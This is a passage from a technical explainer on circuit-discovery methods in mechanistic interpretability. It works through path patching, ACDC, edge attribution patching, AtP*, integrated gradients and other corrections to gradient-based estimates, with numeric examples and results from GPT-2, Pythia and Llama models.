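MLP 0 behaves as expected for the start of a chain. MLPs 1 and 2 act more like substitutes, since disabling both lowers the metric by 1.107, more than the sum of the 0.374 and 0.517 drops from disabling them separately. MLPs 2 and 3 are harder to interpret because Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 3 relies on MLP 2, yet the pair's xINT is positive. If both findings are right, MLP 3 receives useful input from MLP 2 but can also compensate for its loss, and the compensation has the larger effect on xINT. Testing for a connection by the sign of xINT would therefore miss the one between MLPs 2 and 3.

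## Path patching: testing a connection from one component to another

Path patching tests a connection directly instead of inferring it from an interaction. It changes only what a later component (the receiver) gets from an earlier one (the sender), then measures how much the output changes.

### The procedure, run by run

Take induction head 5.5 as the sender and S-inhibition head 8.6 as the receiver. Wang and colleagues use noising and four runs:

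1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt, store the output of every head, and record the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give 5.5 its corrupted output. Freeze every other head by overwriting its output with its value from run 2, so that it can't respond to the change. Record the input that 8.6 would now receive.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with nothing frozen and with 5.5 back at its clean output. Insert the recorded input into 8.6, let everything after it recompute, and record the logit difference.

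The effect of the connection is the difference between the results of runs 4 and 2. Run 4 is necessary because the corrupted output of 5.5 also reaches the logits by other routes in run 3. In run 4, the change reaches them only through the input of 8.6.

The receiver can be a head's query, key or value input, or several heads at once. It can also be the final residual stream, in which case the test measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

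Freezing removes every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Wang and colleagues leave the MLPs and the normalisation steps unfrozen, so their "direct" paths may still run through MLPs. A stricter version freezes those too, and needs no third run. Since the receiver reads a sum, a researcher can subtract the sender's clean output from that sum and add its corrupted output:

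$$x_{\text{new}} = x - A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $x$ is the receiver's input before normalisation and $A$ is the sender's output. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes path patching as intervening on an edge, whereas ordinary activation patching intervenes on a node.

### What freezing changes

Suppose that $u$ reaches $v$ directly with weight 1 and through a third component $m$ with weight 0.5, and that $v$ reaches the output with weight 2:

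$$m = 0.5u, \qquad v = u + m, \qquad Y = 2v$$

Let $u$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Test | $u$ as $v$ receives it | $m$ | $v$ | $Y$ | Drop in $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | |
| Patch $u$, freeze $m$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch $u$, leave $m$ free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first result, 2, measures how much the output depends on $v$ reading what $u$ itself wrote, which is what an arrow from $u$ to $v$ in a circuit diagram should represent. The second result, 3, measures how much of $u$'s effect reaches the output through $v$, whatever route it took to get to $v$. This is the number to use when asking whether $v$ mediates the effect of $u$.

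Wang and colleagues freeze $m$ if it is an attention head, which gives 2, but let it recompute if it is an MLP, which gives 3. An edge in the IOI circuit therefore means that no other head lies between the two components it connects, though an MLP might.

The blocked patch from the last section also gives 3 here. In a nonlinear model, it can give a different result from unfrozen path patching, even though both compare the same two values of $v$. Under noising, $u$'s other routes to the output carry clean values throughout the path patching comparison and corrupted values throughout the blocked patch comparison.

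The direct effect can also be larger than the total effect. If $m$ had weight −1, freezing it would still give 2, but leaving it free would give 0 because the two routes would cancel. Lieberum and colleagues compared direct and total effects on the answers that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, gave to multiple-choice questions. Among the 45 heads and MLPs with the largest direct effects, the top two had much smaller total effects, for which the team had no satisfying explanation. Head 18 in layer 24 instead had a total effect far above its direct one. It supplies information to the heads that pick out the correct letter, so most of its influence is indirect and a ranking by direct effect understates it.

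### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit by repeating the test. They began with the logits as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. The heads with large effects became the next receivers, and so on towards the input.

| Receiver | Where the senders act | Heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | End of the prompt | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (helpful); 10.7, 11.10 (harmful) |
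| Queries of the name movers | End of the prompt | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Keys of the induction heads | "went" | 2.2, 4.11 |

The third row partly answers the question about heads 5.5 and 8.6. The signal from 5.5 reaches the S-inhibition heads without passing through another head. But Wang and colleagues patched the values of those heads as a group, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the signal goes to 8.6.

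Patching the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads separately also showed that heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model through the values and hurt it through the keys. Ordinary patching would hide this because it replaces the whole output of head 0.1 or 3.0, which combines the opposite effects into one score.

Path patching finds a connection without showing what passes along it, so Wang and colleagues examined each new group of heads separately. When they patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They also checked what a name mover would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

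A backward search finds only senders that matter through receivers already identified, and researchers must choose which receivers to follow at each step. Wang and colleagues followed the name movers' queries but not their keys or values. They argued that the values just copy names and that the keys probably contain little about the task. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't come from path patching.

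GPT-2 small kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the finished circuit was replaced by an average. A harder test compared the circuit with the full model after the same heads were removed from both. Removing random sets of heads affected the two about equally, but a search for bad cases found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09 logits. The circuit therefore leaves out parts of the model that matter once other heads are gone.

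### From one connection to a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, used path patching to test a whole explanation. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and feeds the corrupted input to all the others. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same. The IOI search, by contrast, looked for patches that changed the output a lot.

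The difficulty is that paths share components, so corrupting one path would normally disturb others. The solution is to give each path its own copy of the input. For the two-component model from the first section, this means

$$e + u(e) + v\big(e + u(e)\big) \;\longrightarrow\; e_1 + u(e_2) + v\big(e_3 + u(e_4)\big)$$

When all four copies are equal, the output is unchanged. The researcher tests the claim that $v$ does not use $u$'s output by setting $e_4$ to the corrupted input and keeping the other three clean. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that this is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

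Their score compares the change in output with the change from a baseline hypothesis in which none of the paths under study matter:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change under the hypothesis}}{\text{average change under the baseline}}$$

They applied path patching to induction in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a model predicts "athan" because that token followed "N" before. In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer labels each token with the one before it. Induction heads in the second layer then attend to a token whose label matches the current token, and copy it.

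The standard account has three parts, one each for the induction heads' values, queries and keys. Tested separately, they explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the effect. Tested together, they explained only 28.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in stages:

- Other first-layer heads also pass on information about the current token, and adding them raised the score to 48.6%.
- Allowing matches on up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%.
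- One of the two induction heads also makes earlier tokens more likely to recur in general, even without a matching context. Adding the paths for this raised it to 73.5%.

They found the last of these by looking at tokens where the patched model did worse than the original, such as the second occurrence of "Newport". So the standard account describes a real mechanism but covers less than a third of what these heads do on ordinary text.

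A high score shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but the set may be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of five identical voters deciding by majority. Any three explain the result perfectly, so the test gives no reason to include the other two. The score also applies only to the inputs tested.

### Pruning a graph edge by edge

The searches so far required a person to choose receivers or propose paths. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and visits the components in order from output to input. At each one, it does the following for every incoming edge:

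1. Replace the value on that edge with its corrupted value.
2. Measure how much further the model's output distribution moves from the original, using KL divergence.
3. If the increase is below a threshold, delete the edge for good, so that it carries its corrupted value in all later tests. Otherwise restore it.

On the year task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five component types in the known circuit.

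Because ACDC's deletions are permanent, the order in which it tests edges can matter. If two edges form an OR gate, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results, though they don't attribute it to an OR gate.

ACDC also tends to miss the negative name movers. These heads lower the logit difference, so when ACDC uses that metric, removing them raises the score and ACDC leaves them out of the circuit. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds. The choice of replacement activations also mattered. On two small compiled transformers, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

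*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) automates the head-by-head search of Wang and colleagues. It first prunes heads that seem irrelevant, which cuts the number of candidates by 56% on average. It then adds a sender to the circuit if the sender's effect differs from the average by at least a set number of standard deviations, and the threshold is higher for heads in early layers. On one of the paper's tasks, a circuit found by pruning alone did better than the path-patching circuit, although it lacked some of that circuit's heads. The circuit that path patching finds therefore isn't necessarily the best one or the only good one.

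Edge pruning has since moved to larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran ACDC on the Pythia family and found that, for models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a gradient-based estimate kept 2–15%. The number of edges to search depends more on the number of layers and heads than on the number of parameters. Pythia-410M has about 81,000 edges, while the larger Pythia-1B, with fewer layers and heads, has about 10,000.

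### The same edge at different positions

Wang and colleagues specified the token position of every head in their circuit. Automated methods usually sum an edge's scores over all positions instead. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two problems with summing. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, and an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

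They measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing the cancellation replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, and ranking edges by their largest score at any one position replaced 17.5%. Repeating the same ranking on different samples of prompts replaced less than 4%.

Their method scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges that cross positions inside an attention head. To score one of these cross-position edges, they change a single query, key or value vector, recompute the head's output with the other vectors unchanged, and estimate the effect on the metric with a gradient. For example, this can distinguish what an S-inhibition head at the end of the prompt reads at the second "John" from what it reads at other positions.

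To give prompts of different lengths a common set of positions, Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt. On three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the position-aware circuits reproduced the models' behaviour with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position.

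### One whole path at a time

An edge's score still combines the effects of several paths, because the receiver's altered output goes to everything that takes it as input. In the example with $u$, $m$ and $v$, suppose that 1.5 of $v$'s weight on the output is direct and 0.5 goes through a later component $n$. The edge from $u$ to $v$ still scores 2, with 1.5 coming from the path $u \to v \to Y$ and 0.5 from $u \to v \to n \to Y$.

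Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, separate them by passing on only the change. If $\Delta_u$ is the change in what $u$ sends, then

$$\Delta_v = v(x_v + \Delta_u) - v(x_v)$$

where $x_v$ is $v$'s normal input. They add $\Delta_v$ to the input of the next component on the path and to nothing else, and continue in this way to the logits.

There are too many paths to test them all, so the search works backwards from the logits and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. Brunello and colleagues assume that a longer path can't have a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption fails when effects cancel. If two paths that extend the same partial path contribute +1 and −1, the partial path scores 0 and the search drops both.

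On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method found 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Neither figure penalises it for adding components or edges beyond the known circuit. On a public benchmark for circuit discovery, where higher is better, it scored 2.24 on this task, close to the 2.30 of ordinary edge patching. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.35, against 1.21 for edge patching and 0.28 for a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect the search covered too few of the larger model's paths. Isolating a path gives it a clearer meaning, but so far that hasn't produced better circuits.

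### Head pairs in five reasoning models

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses path patching without freezing to study how five models write out a logical deduction, in particular how they select a premise, determine whether to stop adding premises, and select a rule. The models are Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and phi-4.

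They first rank heads by ordinary denoising. Then, for each pair of top heads in different layers, they run the clean prompt with the sender corrupted, record the receiver's altered output, and insert only that output into a fresh clean run. They score each pair by the normalised noising effect of that last patch.

This corresponds to the 3 in the earlier example. Nguyen and colleagues state that their edges don't establish direct communication between two heads. How much this matters varies from edge to edge. One of their diagrams has an edge from head 3 in layer 12 to head 4 in layer 13. No head lies between those two, so freezing the other heads would make no difference, and only the MLP in layer 12 could relay the signal. Another edge runs from layer 10 to layer 14, and heads in the three layers between them could relay the signal.

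They also warn that the score favours strong receivers. Suppose one receiver accounts for 30% of the gap and half of that effect comes from the sender, while another accounts for 5% and all of that effect comes from the sender. In a linear model, the first scores 15% and the second 5%, even though the second depends more on the sender.

This weakens the conclusion by Nguyen and colleagues that some of the late heads are hubs that integrate information. Their diagrams show the ten strongest edges among the top five heads for each role, and a head with a large effect of its own would have many of those edges even if it weren't a hub. Dividing each score by the receiver's own patch effect would make the comparison fairer, as long as that effect isn't close to zero.

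The evidence for the heads themselves is better. On new prompts, patching the top 30 heads for a decision, about 3% of the heads in Llama, restored nearly all of the gap for choosing premises and rules, and roughly 60–85% for stopping. But those tests patch whole heads, so they don't check whether the proposed connections between the heads are right.

### A near-zero result in Pythia-1B

Low scores need the same care. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Pythia-1B eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The model never preferred "dog", compared with 56% of the time when the labels were balanced.

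To find the heads responsible, Liu projected each head's output onto the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits. Heads 10.5 and 11.2 pushed hardest towards "cat". Path patching between them gave 1.6% mediation, which Liu reads as a sign that they act in parallel, with neither relaying the other's signal.

Liu gives no formula for the 1.6% and doesn't say what the test froze. Freezing can't change the result, because the heads are in neighbouring layers and Pythia runs the attention heads and the MLP of a layer in parallel, so no component lies between them. The relay is weak on either reading of the 1.6%. Patching 10.5 alone restores 16.7% of the gap in the probability of "dog". About a tenth of 10.5's effect goes through 11.2 if the 1.6% is a share of the whole gap, and almost none does if it is a share of 10.5's effect.

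Two other things could produce a low score, though. Head 11.2 isn't among the eight heads with the largest patch effects, so it may be too weak a receiver to produce a high score whatever it reads. Also, Liu's other patches replace activations only at the final token. If this one did the same, it missed anything that 10.5 writes at earlier tokens for 11.2 to read.

The step from "no relay" to "independent" is weaker still. The four heads with the largest individual effects restore 87.6% of the gap when patched together. None restores more than 16.7% alone, so their separate effects add up to at most 66.8%. These heads therefore don't contribute independently on this metric, although part of the excess over that sum may come from measuring probabilities. Head 11.2 isn't one of the four, so its relationship with 10.5 is untested. Patching the two together and comparing the result, in log-odds,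 with the sum of their separate effects would test it.

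## Attribution patching: replacing model runs with gradients

Every patching method described so far needs at least one extra model run for each component, connection or path it tests. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one takes a forward pass. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda) proposed using gradients to estimate all of these effects at once. The method treats the network as linear between the original and patched activations, which works well for some components and badly for others.

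### The first-order estimate

Keep the corrupted prompt fixed and treat the metric as a function $m(a)$ of one component's output $a$. Denoising moves that output from its corrupted value to its clean one. A Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) = m(a_{\text{corr}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla_a m(a_{\text{corr}}) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

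Dropping the higher-order terms leaves an estimate of the patch effect:

$$E_u \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla_a m(a_{\text{corr}})$$

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the component's output. The dot product multiplies the change in each number by its slope and adds up the results. For noising, the two runs swap roles and the gradient comes from the clean run.

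The estimate needs a forward pass on each prompt, to store the outputs of all components, and a backward pass from the metric, to get the gradients. One backward pass is enough for every component because of the chain rule. In the linear model from the section on paired patching, $v = 1.5u + w$ and $Y = u + 2v$. The backward pass starts at $Y$ and computes the slope of $Y$ with respect to $v$, which is 2. It then uses this to compute the slope with respect to $u$, which is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. On the clean prompt $u$ is higher by 1 and $v$ by 2.5, so their scores are 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 2.5 = 5. These exactly match the patch effects that earlier required separate runs. In a transformer, the gradients at the first layer likewise depend on the gradients at all later layers, so a backward pass computes those along the way.

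A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up.

Linearity also makes the scores additive, so an attention layer's score is exactly the sum of its heads' scores, even when the heads interact. Attribution patching therefore can't replace joint patching for detecting interactions, and Nanda calls it badly suited to studying how several components work together.

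### Edge attribution patching

The same three passes can also score connections. An edge's score is the dot product of the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input. In the last section's example, $u$ reaches $v$ both directly and through $m$, and $Y = 2v$. The slope at $v$'s input is 2 and $u$ changes by 1, so the edge from $u$ to $v$ has a score of 2. This matches path patching with $m$ frozen. The backward pass has already computed the gradient at every receiver, so scoring all the edges requires only additional dot products.

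*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) turns attribution patching into a circuit-finding method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP averages the absolute score of each edge over many prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the highest averages. On IOI and the year task, EAP separated the edges of the known circuits from the rest better than ACDC did, even though ACDC measures each edge's effect by actually patching it. On the Python documentation task, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence.

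EAP can do well on this kind of test even when its estimates are inaccurate, because it only has to rank the edges of a circuit that people found by hand above the others. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the true effects of patching each edge and found only a weak relationship ($R^2$ = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. They got better results on this task by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that EAP kept.

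They also point out that ACDC's usual metric, KL divergence from the clean output, doesn't work for noising with attribution patching. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in an unpatched clean run, so its gradient there is also zero and every edge scores 0. Noising therefore needs another metric, such as the logit difference.

### When the slope is misleading

Suppose the metric is a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and a patch lowers its input from 6 to −1. The metric falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a change of about −0.73. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the input change of −7 and gets an estimate of about −0.02, roughly one fortieth of the true effect.

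For the reverse patch, from −1 to 6, the gradient overestimates the change instead. The slope at −1 is 0.197, so the estimate is 1.38, nearly twice the true change of 0.73. A sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so its output could never change by that much.

Integrated gradients, an older method for explaining neural networks, avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole distance:

$$E_u = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a m\big(a_{\text{corr}} + t\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\big)\, dt$$

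This is exact for any smooth metric, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few points. In the sigmoid example, we can split the distance from 6 to −1 into seven equal steps and take the slope in the middle of each:

| Input | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

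The average slope is 0.105, and multiplying by −7 gives −0.733, very close to the true −0.729.

But the intermediate points differ for each component, so the components can no longer share a backward pass. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching every head exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes. Integrated gradients for one component at a time is therefore useful for checking other estimates but not for saving compute.

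EAP-IG, a version that needs less compute, moves the whole input between the two prompts in steps. At each step it runs one forward and one backward pass and scores every edge, so the number of passes depends on the number of steps and not on the number of components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which argues for judging a circuit by whether it reproduces the model's behaviour and not just by its overlap with a known circuit.

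But EAP-IG does not estimate the effect of a single patch. The AND gate from earlier can be written as a product, $Y = A \times B$. Plain attribution patching gets the effect of $A$ right in both directions, 0 for denoising and 1 for noising, because the product is linear in $A$ when $B$ is fixed. When EAP-IG raises both inputs together, the slope with respect to $A$ goes from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. This splits the interaction equally between $A$ and $B$ and matches neither patch's effect. It may still be a reasonable way to choose edges for a circuit. In Zhang and Wang's tests, circuits from EAP-IG recovered more of the model's performance than EAP's in all six settings, but they did better in only three on a second measure, which penalises any deviation from the full model.

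### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching misses. They consider these a worse problem than false positives, which a few exact patches can rule out. They used noising on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and treated each query, key, value and head output at each token position as a separate component.

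Many of the missed components were queries and keys. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is a sigmoid of how well that key matches the query. The sigmoid example therefore also applies to a head whose attention to a token drops from 99.8% to 27%. The attention is saturated on the clean prompt, so the gradient there is close to zero and greatly underestimates the drop.

The remedy is to compute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them:

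$$\hat{E} = (A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial A}$$

Here $A$ holds the head's attention weights. For a query, $A_{\text{patched}}$ is computed from the corrupted query and the clean keys. A key takes more computation because every later query can attend to it, but changing one key changes only one score per query and rescales that query's other weights by the same factor. With this shortcut, correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

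The other kind of miss occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

To guard against this, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores, dividing by one less than the number of layers because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example gives a score of 5, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.05. The average is therefore (5 + 10 × 0.05)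 / 11 = 0.5. This matches the true effect only by coincidence. GradDrop is meant just to keep such a component from disappearing from the ranking.

Some evidence suggests that cancellation is the cause. Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three most badly missed neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

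AtP\* combines the two remedies. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the compute needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them with exact patches. Plain attribution patching outperformed every alternative that didn't use gradients, including patching components in random groups or in fixed blocks, and AtP\* did better still. The advantage largely held when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because when a component's effects cancel on one prompt, they often don't cancel on the next. For such averages, they recommend correcting only the queries and keys and using the plain estimate for neurons.

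### Checking for missed components

AtP\* can still miss components with large effects, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They set aside the components with the highest scores, such as the top 1,024, and patch random subsets of the rest, one subset per run. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects are additive, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its size. The largest of these bounds limits how large an effect any missed component could have.

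The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that effects add up. Kramár and colleagues show that when components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by the sum of its interactions with all the others, multiplied by the probability that a subset includes any given component. Smaller subsets reduce this bias but require more runs for the same confidence. In circuits like IOI, where some heads have interactions as large as their own effects, a low bound from large subsets would be weak evidence that no important component was missed.

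### Small patches work better than large ones

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on IOI in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole layers except the first MLP, but poorly for that MLP and the residual stream.

Zhang and Wang later measured the gap. The table gives the median relative error for four kinds of component in Pythia-410M, on prompts where a random token replaced one of the original tokens.

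| Component | Median error |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% |

The two rows for neurons show an easy way to improve the estimate. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has exactly the same effect on the model, but the gradient has to approximate that function only when the patch comes before it. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch after the function.

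Nanda blames much of the residual stream's error on normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, a patch changes it from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the metric is the first number after rescaling. The metric falls from 1 to 0, but the estimated change is 0. This is because the slope at (1, 0) is zero in both directions: rescaling undoes any lengthening of the vector, and a slight turn hardly changes the first number. If we treat the vector's length as a constant when computing the gradient, the slope with respect to the first number becomes 1 and the estimate is −1, which is correct. Nanda recommends this adjustment for large patches. Patching a single head causes much less error because it usually turns the stream only slightly.

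The first MLP has a different problem. In GPT-2 small, it acts largely as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so there's little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between one token's embedding and another's.

### Adding the second-order term

The largest term that attribution patching drops is usually the second-order one. If $\delta$ is the change in the component's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that output, then

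$$E_u = \delta \cdot \nabla_a m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

This is curvature along the component's own change, whereas INT came from curvature between a component and its bypass. Zhang and Wang compute the extra term without building the full matrix, by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction $\delta$.

One such correction is not enough for the sigmoid. At an input of 6, the second-order term is −0.060, so the corrected estimate is −0.077, while the true effect is −0.73. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version splits the patch into equal parts and corrects each part separately. With five parts, the estimate is −0.755 and takes ten backward passes. The seven plain gradients from earlier came closer to the true effect.

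On real models, they measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of those effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
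| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation. Splitting the patch into five fixed this. No method helped much on facts, which is odd because integrated gradients should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Going from 10 steps to 35 didn't help on the Pythia task either, and the error at 35 steps was 18.5%. Part of the remaining error seems to come from something other than curvature, such as numerical precision or a mismatch between the estimated patch and the real one.

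The cost is also less attractive than it first appears. Zhang and Wang count backward passes per head, but they also describe computing the correction for all heads with two backward passes per prompt. These can't give the same result unless the heads don't interact. If all the heads change together, the correction for head $i$ becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other head. Keeping only the head's own term takes a separate backward pass for each head, and an exact patch is cheaper than that.

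Their correction may be more useful as a warning that an estimate is unreliable. They divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate, call the ratio a reliability score, and suggest flagging estimates that score above 0.3. The sigmoid example scores 3.5. In tests on Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones were that far off. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it flagged the previous token head 4.11, which has the seventh-largest true effect but ranked only 27th by attribution patching. One correction moved it up to 12th.

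Zhang and Wang also argue that remedies like AtP\* address the wrong problem, because most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. They found almost no correlation between the curvature of single neurons and that of the whole network. This is compatible with Kramár and colleagues' findings about saturated attention, because Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which come after the head's own softmax, whereas Kramár and colleagues found the problem in queries and keys, which come before it.

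### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the three passes but change the rules of the backward pass. They borrow these from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer, so that the shares keep adding up to the same total. In practice this means treating certain quantities as constants:

- in normalisation, the factor that rescales the vector;
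- in an activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, that number;
- in attention, the attention weights.

The first rule fixes the two-number example above, so the largest gains should be for large patches. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the correlation between estimated and true effects on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. It also rose markedly for the residual stream, but less for attention outputs.

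Because the attention rule treats attention weights as constants, the backward pass gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit change where the name movers attend, so a researcher who wanted to find them would need a different rule for attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture, and suggest that better rules for attention might close the remaining gap.

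### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

The newest approach leaves the gradient alone and measures its errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt many components' errors have the same sign. They call their method Guided-AP, and it works as follows:

1. Compute the usual estimates for all components.
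2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and pick a few at random from each.
3. Patch these exactly and take the median difference between the true effects and the estimates.
4. Add this median to the estimates of all the components that remain unmeasured.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

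The median matters because a few very large errors can distort the mean. If five sampled errors were −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.30, their median would be −0.03, but their mean would be −0.084, which is too large a shift for most components.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 256 exact patches per layer on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. The baseline used the same running time for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates uncorrected. Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower than the baseline's on IOI, 26% lower on facts and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, the reductions were between 14% and 18%.

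The sample must be random. Shifting the remaining estimates by the median error of the components with the largest estimates nearly doubled the error on IOI compared with no shift. The errors of the largest estimates apparently predict the other errors poorly.

A version for many prompts learns each component's typical error from a few prompts and uses it to correct the component's average effect over the rest. On facts, this cut the error of the averages by 75–79% compared with uncorrected estimates. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the components had been measured mostly on prompts where their estimates were large. The gains also matter less for finding only the most important components, because Guided-AP and the single-prompt baseline both found nearly all of the top ten neurons.

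### Sparse autoencoder features

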